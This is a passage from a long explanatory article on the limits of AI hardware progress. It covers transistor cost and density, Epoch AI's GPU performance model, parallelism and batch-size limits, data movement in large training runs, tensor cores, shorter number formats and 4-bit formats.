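In the published figures, cost per transistor falls only 4% between 5 nm and 3 nm, but the article's wafer prices and areas imply a fall of 21%. The estimates draw on two sources, which may make different assumptions about the mix of circuits or the share of chips that work. Cost per transistor is still falling for logic alone, but it may barely be falling for a real chip with plenty of SRAM.

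There is less evidence for N2. Lammers reports that Geoffrey Yeap, a TSMC vice president, said the process met its targets "at the projected cost", but that does not show whether the cost per transistor fell. N2 increases transistor density by 15%, so the cost per transistor falls only if an N2 wafer costs less than 15% more than a 3 nm wafer.

Wafer prices are also rising on existing processes. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reports that TSMC plans to charge 5 to 10% more for advanced processes in 2027, plus a further 10 to 15% for customers who want extra capacity for AI and other high-performance chips. *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (TechSpot, 2026) adds that Taiwanese chip designers have begun to receive notices of increases. A higher price for the same wafer makes every transistor on it more expensive, regardless of TSMC's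 own costs.

These increases hardly affect the price of today's AI chips, because processor silicon is a small part of their production cost. By Epoch AI's figures, a 25% rise in wafer prices would add less than $240 to the cost of a B200, which sells for roughly $32,000. Cost per transistor would matter more if Nvidia's profit margin shrank or memory became cheaper.

Better transistors also speed up only part of an AI system's work. *Defying Moore* divides the running time of AI programs into work limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth (the rate at which memory delivers data) and by delays. In its example for language models, arithmetic takes 64% of the time, memory transfers 26% and delays 10%. Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm could make the arithmetic 14.5 times as fast and reduce the delays by a factor of about 2.6, but it would not speed up the memory. The overall gain is

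1 / (0.26 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

By a traditional reading of Moore's law, three generations should give an eightfold gain. The estimate of 2.9 depends heavily on the assumption that memory bandwidth stays the same. In practice, AI companies buy faster memory along with faster processors, so whole chips can improve by more than this estimate of the transistors' contribution.

### Physical limits

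Engineers expect several physical effects to stop transistors from shrinking:

- **Tunnelling.** Electrons can pass through a barrier that should block them, and they do so far more often as the barrier gets thinner. A very short transistor therefore conducts even when it is off.
- **Thermal noise.** The random motion of electrons makes voltages fluctuate. The fluctuations grow as capacitance falls, until they can flip a bit by accident.
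- **Lithography errors.** Chip makers print circuits by shining light onto a light-sensitive coating. A smaller feature receives fewer photons, so random variation in their number matters more. If a feature receives 10,000 photons on average, the typical variation is 1%, but with 100 photons it is 10%. Flaws in the coating add to the errors.

Each effect limits a different part of the transistor. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* collects estimates of the minimum sizes, about 3 nm for the length of the gate and 1.3 nm for the thickness of the insulation beneath it. Researchers have built a prototype with a conducting channel about 0.7 nm thick.

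### Epoch AI's model of the limit

Epoch AI turned these limits into a forecast. It fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, using their speed in the 32-bit format without tensor cores:

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size in nm)

The cores here are the GPU's individual arithmetic units. Doubling their number makes a GPU about 1.9 times as fast, and halving the process size adds 32%. Together, the two variables account for 95% of the variation in speed, but the number of cores alone accounts for 93.6%, so smaller transistors matter mostly because they make room for more cores.

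The model then extends both trends until each reaches a limit. Process size had halved about every 4.8 years, and Epoch AI assumed that it would stop shrinking somewhere between 0.7 and 3 nm, with a median of 1.5 nm. After that, designers could add cores only by using fewer transistors in each one. The lowest figure for any GPU in the data was about 600,000 transistors per core, and the lowest for a GPU used for AI was about 2.4 million. In the model, speed stops increasing once transistors per core also reach a limit in that range.

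Epoch AI sampled 1,000 combinations of limits and growth rates. In the median case, transistors stop shrinking around 2030 and all growth in speed ends around 2033, at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Epoch AI forecasts that growth will end between 2027 and 2035, and concludes that further gains will become much harder around the mid-2030s.

It also converts the ceiling into 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar, assuming three years of use. That looks like a mistake, because a GPU running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for three years performs about 10²² operations in total, which still has to be divided by the GPU's price. For a $2,000 card, the ceiling would be roughly 5 × 10¹⁸ to 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per dollar.

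### Testing the model on newer chips

Nvidia's published specifications for GPUs released after 2021 provide a check on the model. The three GPUs in the table all use transistors from TSMC's 5 nm family, so the predictions use a process size of 5 nm.

| GPU | Cores | Predicted speed, trillion FLOP/s | Actual speed, trillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (2022) | 16,384 | 46 | 83 |
| H100 (2022) | 16,896 | 47 | 67 |
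| RTX 5090 (2025) | 21,760 | 60 | 105 |

The predictions are too low by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. The main reason is clock speed, which Epoch AI left out because it had barely been rising. The RTX 4090 runs at about 2.5 gigahertz, compared with 1.7 for the RTX 3090 of 2020.

The predicted growth rate has been more accurate. Epoch AI expected the speed of top GPUs to double every 2.7 years until they reached the limits. From the RTX 3090 to the RTX 5090, speed doubled about every 2.8 years.

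In the latest generation, the RTX 5090 is 27% faster than the RTX 4090, but the gain did not come from smaller transistors. The chip is 23% larger and the card uses 28% more power. Its launch price was also 25% higher, so speed per dollar hardly changed. Epoch AI had warned that larger GPUs would raise performance without raising price-performance, as happened here.

The RTX 5090 has also passed the low end of the predicted range for the ceiling, even though its transistors are much larger than the size at which the model predicts shrinking will stop. The low end was therefore too low. The ceiling constrains AI less than it seems to, because the model excludes tensor cores and shorter number formats. An H100 using a 16-bit format already reaches the top of the range.

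A deeper problem is that the model uses process size to measure transistor size. Epoch AI found that the two had moved together in the past, but process names have since become even less closely tied to any physical length. Imec, a Belgian research centre for chip technology, plans an "A7" process (nominally 0.7 nm) with a gate pitch of 36 to 40 nm and a metal pitch of 13 to 15 nm, according to slides by Samavedam. That process would not be at the atomic limit, so the model's dates depend partly on how companies name their products.

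### What the roadmaps show

Industry roadmaps give real dimensions, but their dates have been unreliable too. According to Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*, an early white paper for IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices & Systems* predicted that shrinking would keep reducing the cost of chips until 2024, by which time gate pitch would have reached its limit of 24 nm. Shrinking did not end in 2024, but it slowed long before gate pitch reached that limit. Samavedam's slides give a gate pitch of 42 to 45 nm for 2 nm processes.

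In 2021, there was still a good case for expecting transistor density to rise much further. Epoch AI cites one estimate that it could improve 20-fold to 100-fold, with the higher figure depending on stacked circuits. Density on the most advanced processes had doubled about every 2.5 years for half a century, and earlier predictions that this growth would end had been wrong. The industry roadmap in 2021 implied about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, roughly 20 times the density of GPUs at the time. Beyond that, manufacturers might stack layers of logic, as they already did with flash memory. A stack of 100 layers on a large chip could hold about 100 trillion transistors.

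By late 2025, the densest chips on sale were only about 35% denser than those of late 2020, while the old trend predicted about a fourfold gain. The gap may partly reflect timing, because N2 chips had not yet reached the market and density had also fallen behind the trend before earlier generations arrived. The 2021 estimate gave too little attention to the stall in SRAM, as its author conceded.

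The roadmap had also slipped. In 2021 it forecast a half-pitch (half the distance between the centres of neighbouring wires) of 8 nm for 2028, seven years away. By 2025 it had moved that date to 2033, eight years away, with 7 nm a year later.

The roadmap's explanation is that chip makers have had less need to shrink. Engineers now design the transistor and the circuit layout together, which lets them pack cells more tightly without printing finer lines. They can also move the power wires to the back of the chip, which frees space on the front for signal wires and allows smaller cells. According to Wccftech, companies also have less reason to move to a new process immediately because packaging lets them build a large processor from several smaller chips, called chiplets.

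This is a reasonable explanation for the delay, but it does not restore the old trend. Better layouts raise density, but designers can move the power wires only once. Chiplets let a company put more silicon in one package, and smaller chips are less likely to contain a defect, which saves some money. Otherwise, twice as much silicon still costs about twice as much.

The next large gain in density will probably come from stacking the two kinds of transistor that logic circuits use, instead of placing them side by side. Patel, Koch and Xie (2024), in *Intel GenAI For Yield, TSMC CFET & 3D Stacking*, expect the first generation to give 1.5 to 2 times the density around 2030. They say ordinary shrinking is in a "long tail", where each step takes longer and brings a smaller gain.

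Heat will be harder to manage in such designs. Patel and colleagues describe AMD simulations in which moving power delivery to the back of a chip could reduce its performance by up to 5%, because thinner silicon carries heat away less well. Stacking makes this worse by putting more transistors under the same surface. Wires are also a problem because their resistance rises as they get thinner.

The expected date for stacked transistors may already be slipping. According to a Tom's Hardware report on imec's 2026 roadmap, the current type of transistor will remain in use for another seven years, which would put stacked transistors around 2033. Gate pitch would stop shrinking in 2030, and new processes now arrive about every three years instead of every two.

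SemiWiki projects a density of about 757 million transistors per square millimetre by 2034, assuming stacked transistors arrive around 2029. TechInsights' figure for N2 in 2025 is 313 million, so the projection implies growth of about 10% a year, or a doubling every seven years. Even if the price of a square millimetre of silicon stayed constant, density would provide only about a third of the doublings needed to keep GPU price-performance growing at its long-run rate of 33% a year.

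## How GPUs replaced faster cores with more cores

When single cores stopped getting much faster, GPU designers used the extra transistors from each new manufacturing process to build more arithmetic units that work at the same time. AI companies then connected GPUs into clusters, the largest of which now contain hundreds of thousands of them. But every training run includes steps that have to happen one after another, and adding chips does little to speed those up.

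### How a GPU works

A CPU (central processing unit) is the main processor of an ordinary computer. It has at most a few hundred cores, each designed to finish a single task quickly. Much of each core's area goes to circuits that predict which instructions come next, reorder them to avoid delays and keep recently used data close by. These circuits speed up ordinary programs, where an instruction often needs the result of the one before it.

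A GPU devotes more of its area to arithmetic. Its arithmetic units are grouped into blocks that Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. An H100 has 132 of them, each with 128 units for 32-bit numbers, which gives the 16,896 "cores" on its specification sheet. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that different blocks can run different instructions at the same time, but each block applies one instruction to many data items at once. One set of control circuits can therefore serve many arithmetic units. If a core is a unit that follows its own stream of instructions, the H100 has closer to 132 cores than 16,896.

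Each unit can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. At just under 2 gigahertz, 16,896 units can do about 67 trillion operations per second, not counting the chip's tensor cores.

GPUs also handle delays differently from CPUs. Programmers divide the work into threads, each of which applies the same instructions to its own data, and Nvidia's hardware runs the threads in groups of 32. Fetching a number from main memory can take hundreds of clock cycles. While one group waits, the hardware switches to another that already has its data. Switching takes almost no time because every group's working data stays on the chip.

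Suppose a group computes for 25 cycles and then waits for 375. If 16 groups take turns, the arithmetic units are always busy, even though each group spends 94% of its time waiting. The block gets 16 times as much done as it would with one group, although no group finishes any sooner.

This works only if there are many threads all doing the same thing. If half the threads in a group need one instruction and half need another, the hardware runs the two instructions in turn, and half the units sit idle each time. GPUs are also expensive. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared Nvidia's B300 with two top CPUs of 2025 and found that it used 2.2 to 3.1 times as much power and cost almost five times as much, so the B300 is worth buying only for programs that can keep its units busy.

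### Why neural networks divide so well

Neural networks suit GPUs because most of their computation is matrix multiplication. Each number in the result comes from one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. The computer multiplies the matching entries and adds the products, so the row (1, 2) and the column (3, 4) give 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. No number in the result depends on any other, so the computer can calculate them all at once.

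*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates the size of the matrix multiplications in Falcon-180B, a language model with 180 billion parameters. In a typical one, each GPU calculates about 12.6 million results, each the sum of 12,288 products. That takes about 310 billion operations, or roughly a millisecond on an Nvidia A100 at full speed. There are far more independent results than the chip has arithmetic units.

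A chip also does more arithmetic with each number it fetches when the matrices are larger. Multiplying two matrices with d rows and d columns takes about 2d³ operations, but the chip only has to read or write about 3d² numbers. If d doubles, the arithmetic grows eightfold and the data fourfold. Splitting a multiplication into smaller pieces to share it among more chips reduces the arithmetic per number. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that an H100 using 8-bit numbers needs matrices of about 900 rows and columns to stay busy. With much smaller matrices, it spends most of its time waiting for memory.

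### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that the sequential part of a task limits what extra processors can do. If a share p of the work can run in parallel, n processors speed up the whole task by a factor of

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose 95% of a task can run in parallel. With 1,000 processors, the speedup is 1 / (0.05 + 0.00095), or about 19.6. The speedup can't exceed 20 with any number of processors, because the sequential 5% takes as long as before. The first 20 processors already give a speedup of about 10, and the other 980 less than double it.

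John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories replied in 1988 that people with a bigger computer rarely run the same problem on it. They run a larger one that takes about as long as the old one did. The parallel part grows with the machine, while the sequential part often stays about the same. If sequential work takes up 5% of the time on a machine with 1,000 processors, the speedup over a single processor is

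0.05 + 0.95 × 1,000 ≈ 950

His group had measured speedups of more than 1,000 for three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors.

The two laws agree mathematically. On a single processor, the sequential part of Gustafson's larger problem would take only about 0.005% of the time, and with that fraction Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 950. Amdahl's law measures how much sooner users can finish a fixed job, while Gustafson's measures how much more they can do in a fixed time.

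AI training has followed Gustafson's law. Larger models trained on more data have performed better, so developers with more chips have usually trained a bigger model for weeks or months instead of training the old one in minutes.

### From two GPUs to hundreds of thousands

GPUs originally had separate circuits for different stages of drawing an image. In 2006, Nvidia replaced these with identical units that could do a wider range of calculations, and researchers soon began using them for neural networks. In 2009, Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford reported training a network with 100 million parameters in about a day on a GPU, instead of several weeks on a dual-core CPU.

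The approach became famous in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. It had about 60 million parameters and needed more memory to train than one of their GPUs had, so they split it across two. Training on 1.2 million images took five to six days. In that year's ImageNet competition, the correct label was missing from AlexNet's top five guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

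The table compares AlexNet with two later training runs, using figures from Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. The Transformer is the design behind today's language models.

| Model | GPUs | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 2 | 5–6 days |
| Original Transformer (2017) | 8 | 12 hours |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | about 16,000 | about 2 months |

Between AlexNet and Llama 3.1, training compute grew more from adding GPUs than from making each one faster. The number of GPUs grew about 8,000-fold, while each GPU's peak speed grew about 600-fold, partly because of tensor cores and a shorter number format. Training time grew about tenfold.

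Clusters have kept growing. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* describes 200,000 H100s in its Colossus cluster, though it also gives 180,000. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's datacentre GPUs has grown by only about 62% a year, so most of the increase must come from installing more chips.

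Denser transistors let designers put more arithmetic units on a chip without a matching rise in its cost, which made each operation cheaper. Connecting more chips doesn't make operations cheaper, because twice as many chips cost about twice as much.

Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Developers cannot keep lengthening runs to avoid buying more chips, because new hardware and better methods would make a very long run obsolete before it finished. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects leading developers to reach that length around 2027.

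### Why larger batches stop helping

In each training step, the model processes a batch of text. The computer calculates a change to each parameter for each piece of text, then averages these changes. This average is the gradient. The computer then adjusts the parameters and starts the next step with the new values, so the steps have to happen in order.

The simplest way to use more GPUs is to enlarge the batch and give each GPU a share of it. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, much as a larger opinion poll gives a more accurate result. The developer can then adjust the model more at each step and finish training in fewer steps. But once the gradient is accurate enough, enlarging the batch further hardly improves it.

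The batch size where this starts to happen is the critical batch size. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use a formula that Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2018. If B is the batch size and B꜀ the critical size, reaching a given level of performance takes

tokens = minimum tokens × (1 + B/B꜀)

steps = minimum steps × (1 + B꜀/B)

| Batch size ÷ critical size | Tokens ÷ minimum | Steps ÷ minimum |
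|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

Increasing the batch size from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size cuts the number of steps by a factor of 5.5 and takes less than twice as much text. Another tenfold increase takes 5.5 times as much text, and therefore computation, but cuts the number of steps by less than half.

Bergsma and colleagues fitted this formula to results from models of different sizes. The critical batch size grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens and did not depend on model size. In 2024, Hanlin Zhang and colleagues found nearly the same exponent (0.47) with a different training method. Zhang's group defined the critical batch size as the size at which training takes 20% more tokens than the minimum. By the formula above, that is a fifth of the size at which training takes twice the minimum, so the two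 studies' batch sizes are not directly comparable.

Batch size can grow with the square root of the amount of training text, which slows the rise in the number of steps but doesn't stop it. If developers train on 100 times as much text, they can use batches ten times as large, so the run needs ten times as many steps.

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how the critical batch size changes during training. They trained saved copies of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, further at several batch sizes and looked for the largest batch that did not make the model noticeably worse. The critical size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 17 million tokens.

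They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model with batches that started small and doubled twice. It needed 43% fewer steps than a model trained with small batches throughout, and its final prediction error was slightly lower. A third model used the largest batches from the start. It needed 75% fewer steps than the small-batch model, and its error was less than 0.1% higher, an increase that a developer might well accept to finish training sooner.

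Merrill and colleagues also tested the usual shortcut, which estimates the critical size from the amount of noise in the gradient. Its estimates were several orders of magnitude too low. The theory behind it assumes a simpler training method than developers use for language models.

The critical batch size also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the parameters, as *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) notes. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a study from Nvidia, compared the standard optimizer, AdamW, with two newer ones. AdamW got worse as batches grew beyond the baseline of 25 million tokens, while the newer ones still trained well with batches of up to 100 million. These runs used up to about 5 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth of the largest known training run, so the result may not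 hold at that scale. But it shows that part of the limit on batch size comes from software that researchers can improve.

### Moving data between chips

Even when a large batch is useful, the GPUs have to combine their results after every step. Suppose each GPU holds a full copy of a model with 10 billion parameters. To average the gradients and update its copy, each GPU must receive about two numbers per parameter, however many GPUs take part. At 16 bits per number, that is 40 gigabytes, which takes 0.8 seconds over a typical connection of 50 gigabytes per second.

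With a batch of 4 million tokens, each step needs 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If each GPU does 400 trillion useful operations per second, 100 GPUs take six seconds to do the arithmetic, and the data transfer can happen during that time. With 10,000 GPUs, the arithmetic takes only 0.06 seconds, so they spend most of their time waiting for data.

Engineers reduce this problem by dividing the work in several ways at once:

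- Data parallelism gives each GPU, or group of GPUs, a different part of the batch.
- Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices between GPUs, which then have to exchange results after every one or two multiplications.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU different layers of the model, like stations on an assembly line.
- Expert parallelism works for models in which each token uses only some of the parameters. Different GPUs hold different groups of parameters, called experts.

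The developers of Falcon-180B combined 64-way data parallelism with 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism, for a total of 4,096 GPUs.

In a simple pipeline, later GPUs sit idle until the first results reach them. With s stages and a batch cut into m pieces, the GPUs are idle for a fraction (s − 1) / (s − 1 + m) of the time. With eight stages, that is 47% for a batch cut into eight pieces and 18% for one cut into 32. Better schedules can remove almost all of the idle time, but they still need at least about twice as many pieces as stages, so pipelines also work better with large batches.

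In *The Transistor Cliff*, written soon after GPT-4 came out, Constantin argued that slow memory would prevent AI companies from making up for slower hardware progress by buying more GPUs. In one scenario, training computation could grow only about threefold by 2030, but the computation used in the largest known training run has already grown by much more than that. The calculation treated memory speed as a fixed limit on the whole run. In fact, every additional GPU comes with its own memory, so memory is easier to scale than the connections between GPUs.

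### How large a training run can get

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled all of these constraints to find the largest model that developers could train in three months. They assumed 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently, and GPUs that never fail. In their model, for H100s and models that use all of their parameters for every token, utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain when a training run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

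The corresponding limit for the older A100 is slightly higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The H100 does arithmetic much faster, but its memory and network connections did not improve as much, so it runs short of data sooner.

Developers can go beyond this limit by accepting lower utilisation. When the network is the bottleneck, ten times as many GPUs still give roughly five times the total speed. Eventually, adding more GPUs does not help at all because of latency, the minimum delay before a result is ready. Even a tiny matrix multiplication takes an A100 about 4.5 microseconds, and sending the result to another GPU takes about another 4.5 microseconds.

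Epoch AI considers an example with a latency of 9 microseconds and a model with 120 layers. Each layer needs two multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a step takes at least 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds. Three months is enough for about 1.8 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per batch and 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible model has nearly 400 trillion parameters and takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train.

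This figure is proportional to the square of the batch size and falls with the square of the number of layers. Epoch AI keeps both constant because it expects them to grow at similar rates, so their effects would roughly cancel out.

The lower limit, where utilisation starts to fall, is also very sensitive to the batch size. The table shows three assumptions about how fast the useful batch size grows. The second and third columns show what happens if training computation grows 1,000-fold.

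| Assumed growth of batch size | Batch size | Number of steps | Utilisation starts to fall at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation to the power 1/6 (baseline) | × 3 | × 10 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Tokens to the power 0.47 (Zhang and colleagues) | × 5 | × 6 | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Computation to the power 0.33 (DeepSeek) | × 10 | × 3 | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

The middle assumption has the best support. Two independent studies measured an exponent close to it, but both used much smaller models than today's largest, and the levelling-off that Merrill and colleagues found could mean slower growth in long runs. The baseline relies on the theory of gradient noise that performed badly in Merrill's tests, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph themselves call the DeepSeek version rather optimistic.

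The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach the baseline limit in late 2027 and the middle limit around the end of 2030.

Money may run out before training runs reach these limits. At 64 cents per quintillion useful operations, the cost calculated earlier for an H100, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would cost about $13 billion in chips and electricity. A run of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP would cost about $1.9 trillion, and one at the latency limit about $13 trillion. Newer chips are cheaper per operation, but not by enough to make the larger runs affordable. For the next few years, forecasters should give more weight to budgets than to these limits, unless the useful batch size grows as slowly as in the baseline.

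Utilisation can still fall well before a run reaches them. The model ignores broken GPUs and assumes that the software divides the work as well as possible. Real runs can fall far short of that, as the Beam training run did with 21% utilisation.

### What more chips cannot speed up

Parallelism has replaced faster cores as a source of throughput, the amount of work a system does in a given time. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that one Microsoft site could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's in a month by running them side by side. The site could not necessarily finish a single run in little more than a day. Researchers can test 23 ideas at once, but if each experiment depends on the result of the last, they have to run them one at a time.

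Comparisons with older models can hide this difference. Epoch AI says that Colossus could train GPT-3 in under two hours, while the original run took two weeks. Training GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which 200,000 H100s could do in two hours at about 22% utilisation. But with a batch of 4 million tokens, each GPU would process only 20 tokens per step, and the GPUs would probably spend most of their time exchanging data. With 9 microseconds of latency per multiplication, the 75,000 training steps would take at least four minutes on any number of chips.

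The same problem affects trained models. A language model normally generates one token at a time, and each one has to pass through every layer in order. More chips let a company serve more users at once, but they speed up a single answer much less. To speed up a single answer, engineers have to reduce latency, which has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other important measure of GPU performance, according to Epoch AI.

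## Specialised units and shorter numbers: gains that can be made only once

Between 2012 and 2022, the advertised speed of Nvidia's fastest AI chip rose about a thousandfold. By Nvidia's accounting, smaller transistors contributed a factor of only 2.5. Most of the rest came from adding units that multiply whole matrices at once and from calculating with shorter numbers, and designers are running out of ways to repeat either gain.

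### Tensor cores

Before a GPU can do arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers it applies to. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2023), estimated that this preparation uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A single multiplication and addition uses 1.5 picojoules, so about 95% of the energy goes to preparation.

Nvidia reduced this waste in 2017 by adding tensor cores. A single instruction tells a tensor core to multiply two 4×4 matrices and add the result to a third. Each of the 16 numbers in the result is a sum of four products, so the instruction covers 64 multiplications and 64 additions. The first tensor cores did all of them in one clock cycle. Nvidia's V100 has 640 tensor cores and runs at about 1.53 gigahertz, so its peak speed is

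640 × 128 × 1.53 × 10⁹ ≈ 125 trillion FLOP/s

The overhead is still 30 picojoules, but the chip now spreads it over 128 operations that together use 110 picojoules. The energy per operation falls from about 15.8 picojoules to 1.1, a factor of 14. Since power limits how fast a chip can run, a chip that uses less energy per operation can do more operations per second.

Designers have little left to gain by cutting overhead. In a talk at the National University of Singapore (*NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*), Dally (2026) put the overhead on current GPUs at about 11%, so removing all of it would save only about a tenth of the energy.

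### Why shorter numbers are faster

A floating-point number is a binary version of scientific notation. In the usual 16-bit format, one bit gives the sign, five give the exponent, which sets the size of the number, and ten give the digits. A shorter format has less range, less precision or both.

Neural networks tolerate shorter numbers better than most programs do. Each result is a sum of many products, so small rounding errors partly cancel out. Tensor cores can also keep the running total in a longer format than the numbers they multiply.

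Multiplying shorter numbers takes a much simpler circuit. As in long multiplication by hand, the circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so numbers twice as long take about four times the work. In Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules, and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2.

The resources needed to move a number grow only in proportion to its length. A chip that delivers a fixed number of bits to its arithmetic units each cycle can deliver twice as many numbers when each is half as long. Halving the bits therefore usually doubles the speed rather than quadrupling it. Slides from ACM, a computing society, list Nvidia's A100 at 312 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format, 624 trillion with 8-bit integers and 1,248 trillion with 4-bit integers.

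Specifications for the Titan V, a graphics card from 2017, show how much speed came from shorter numbers and how much from tensor cores. AnandTech lists 13.8 trillion operations per second in a 32-bit format, 27.6 trillion in a 16-bit format and 110 trillion for the tensor cores. Halving the number of bits doubled the speed, and the tensor cores then quadrupled it.

### Skipping zeros

Researchers can set many of a trained network's parameters to zero without making it noticeably less accurate. Multiplying by these zeros is wasted work, but a GPU can't easily skip them when they are scattered at random, because its units work best when numbers arrive in a regular order.

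Nvidia's solution, structured sparsity, requires at least two of every four neighbouring parameters to be zero. The developer trains the model, sets the smallest parameters in each group to zero, and trains it further so that the others compensate. The chip then stores only the remaining parameters and their positions, and uses the positions to pick out the matching inputs.

This has doubled the peak speed of Nvidia's datacentre GPUs since 2020, but only for models that developers have prepared in this way. For any other model, the sparse speed listed on a specification sheet is twice the chip's actual peak. Dally hopes that future chips will skip a larger share of the parameters, as well as zeros in a network's intermediate results.

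### Where the thousandfold gain came from

Nvidia's 2012 K20X could do 3.94 trillion operations per second with 32-bit numbers. The H100 can do about 4,000 trillion with 8-bit numbers and sparsity. Dally broke this gain into four factors in 2023, and his 2026 talk extended the comparison to the Blackwell generation.

| Source of the gain | Ten years to the H100 | Twelve years to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
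| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions, mainly tensor cores | 12.5 | about 13 |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 | 3 |
| Structured sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Two processor dies sold as one GPU | – | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | about 5,000 |

The factor of 13 is the one needed to reach Dally's total of 5,000. In both columns, smaller transistors account for only about 13% of the doublings. On their own, they would have raised speed by less than 10% a year.

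Dally measured the contribution of smaller transistors by performance per watt, which probably understates their importance because they also make room for more circuits. The K20X had about 7 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion. Nvidia could not have fitted the H100's tensor cores on a chip with 7 billion.

The split between formats and instructions is also debatable. Dally credits the move from 32 to 8 bits with a factor of 16, which matches the saving in multiplication circuits. If we go by speed instead, which only doubles each time the number of bits is halved, formats contributed a factor of 4 and complex instructions a factor of 50. Either way, the two together contributed a factor of 200, and both are close to their limits.

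### Huang's law

In a 2018 keynote, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that GPUs had sped up some scientific simulations 25-fold in five years, compared with tenfold under Moore's law. He called this a new law, and others soon named it after him, according to The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*. His tenfold figure for Moore's law was high. It matches the popular version, a doubling every 18 months, whereas a doubling every two years gives less than a sixfold gain in five years.

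People now use the name "Huang's law" for the thousandfold gain in AI speed, which amounts to a doubling every year. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the law is based on a small set of recent chips and mixes number formats. They estimate that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

The difference grows quickly in a long forecast. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's datacentre GPUs grew 62% a year in their data. At that rate, it would multiply by about 127 in ten years, compared with about 1,000 under Huang's law.

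### What shorter formats did to prices

*To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines when it becomes cheaper to generate an AI image again than to keep it on a disk. The answer depends on future GPU prices, so Zheng, Wang and colleagues fitted two trends to the dollar prices of datacentre GPUs, one using each chip's 16-bit speed and the other using its speed in the shortest number format its tensor cores support.

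| Speed used | Fall in price per operation per second | Growth in speed per dollar | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 30% a year | 43% a year | 35-fold |
| Shortest supported format | 41% a year | 69% a year | 196-fold |

After ten years, the faster trend is ahead by a factor of about 5.5, entirely because of shorter numbers. Continuing that trend for another decade by the same means would require halving the length of numbers about two and a half more times, which would reduce 4-bit numbers to roughly 0.7 bits each. Zheng and colleagues use the 16-bit rate in their forecast, which is the safer choice. Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year already excludes most of the effect of shorter numbers.

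### How 4-bit training and inference work

Four bits allow only 16 codes. In the common 4-bit floating-point format, these represent 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6, which is 15 distinct numbers because zero has two codes. A real model's parameters vary much more finely and can be thousands of times smaller, so the chip also needs a scale factor to multiply these numbers by.

Suppose a group of parameters includes 0.011, 0.024 and −0.060. Dividing them by a scale factor of 0.01 gives 1.1, 2.4 and −6, which round to 1, 2 and −6. Multiplying by the scale factor then gives 0.010, 0.020 and −0.060. A single parameter of 0.6 in the same group would force the scale factor up to 0.1, and 0.011 and 0.024 would both round to zero.

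Smaller groups limit the damage from such outliers. Nvidia's format, NVFP4, gives each group of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale factor (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*). This adds half a bit per number, so a "4-bit" number takes about 4.5 bits. An industry-standard alternative, MXFP4, uses groups of 32 and allows only powers of two as scale factors. It takes 4.25 bits per number but is less accurate. In one comparison, a model trained with MXFP4 needed 36% more text to reach the same error as one trained with NVFP4.

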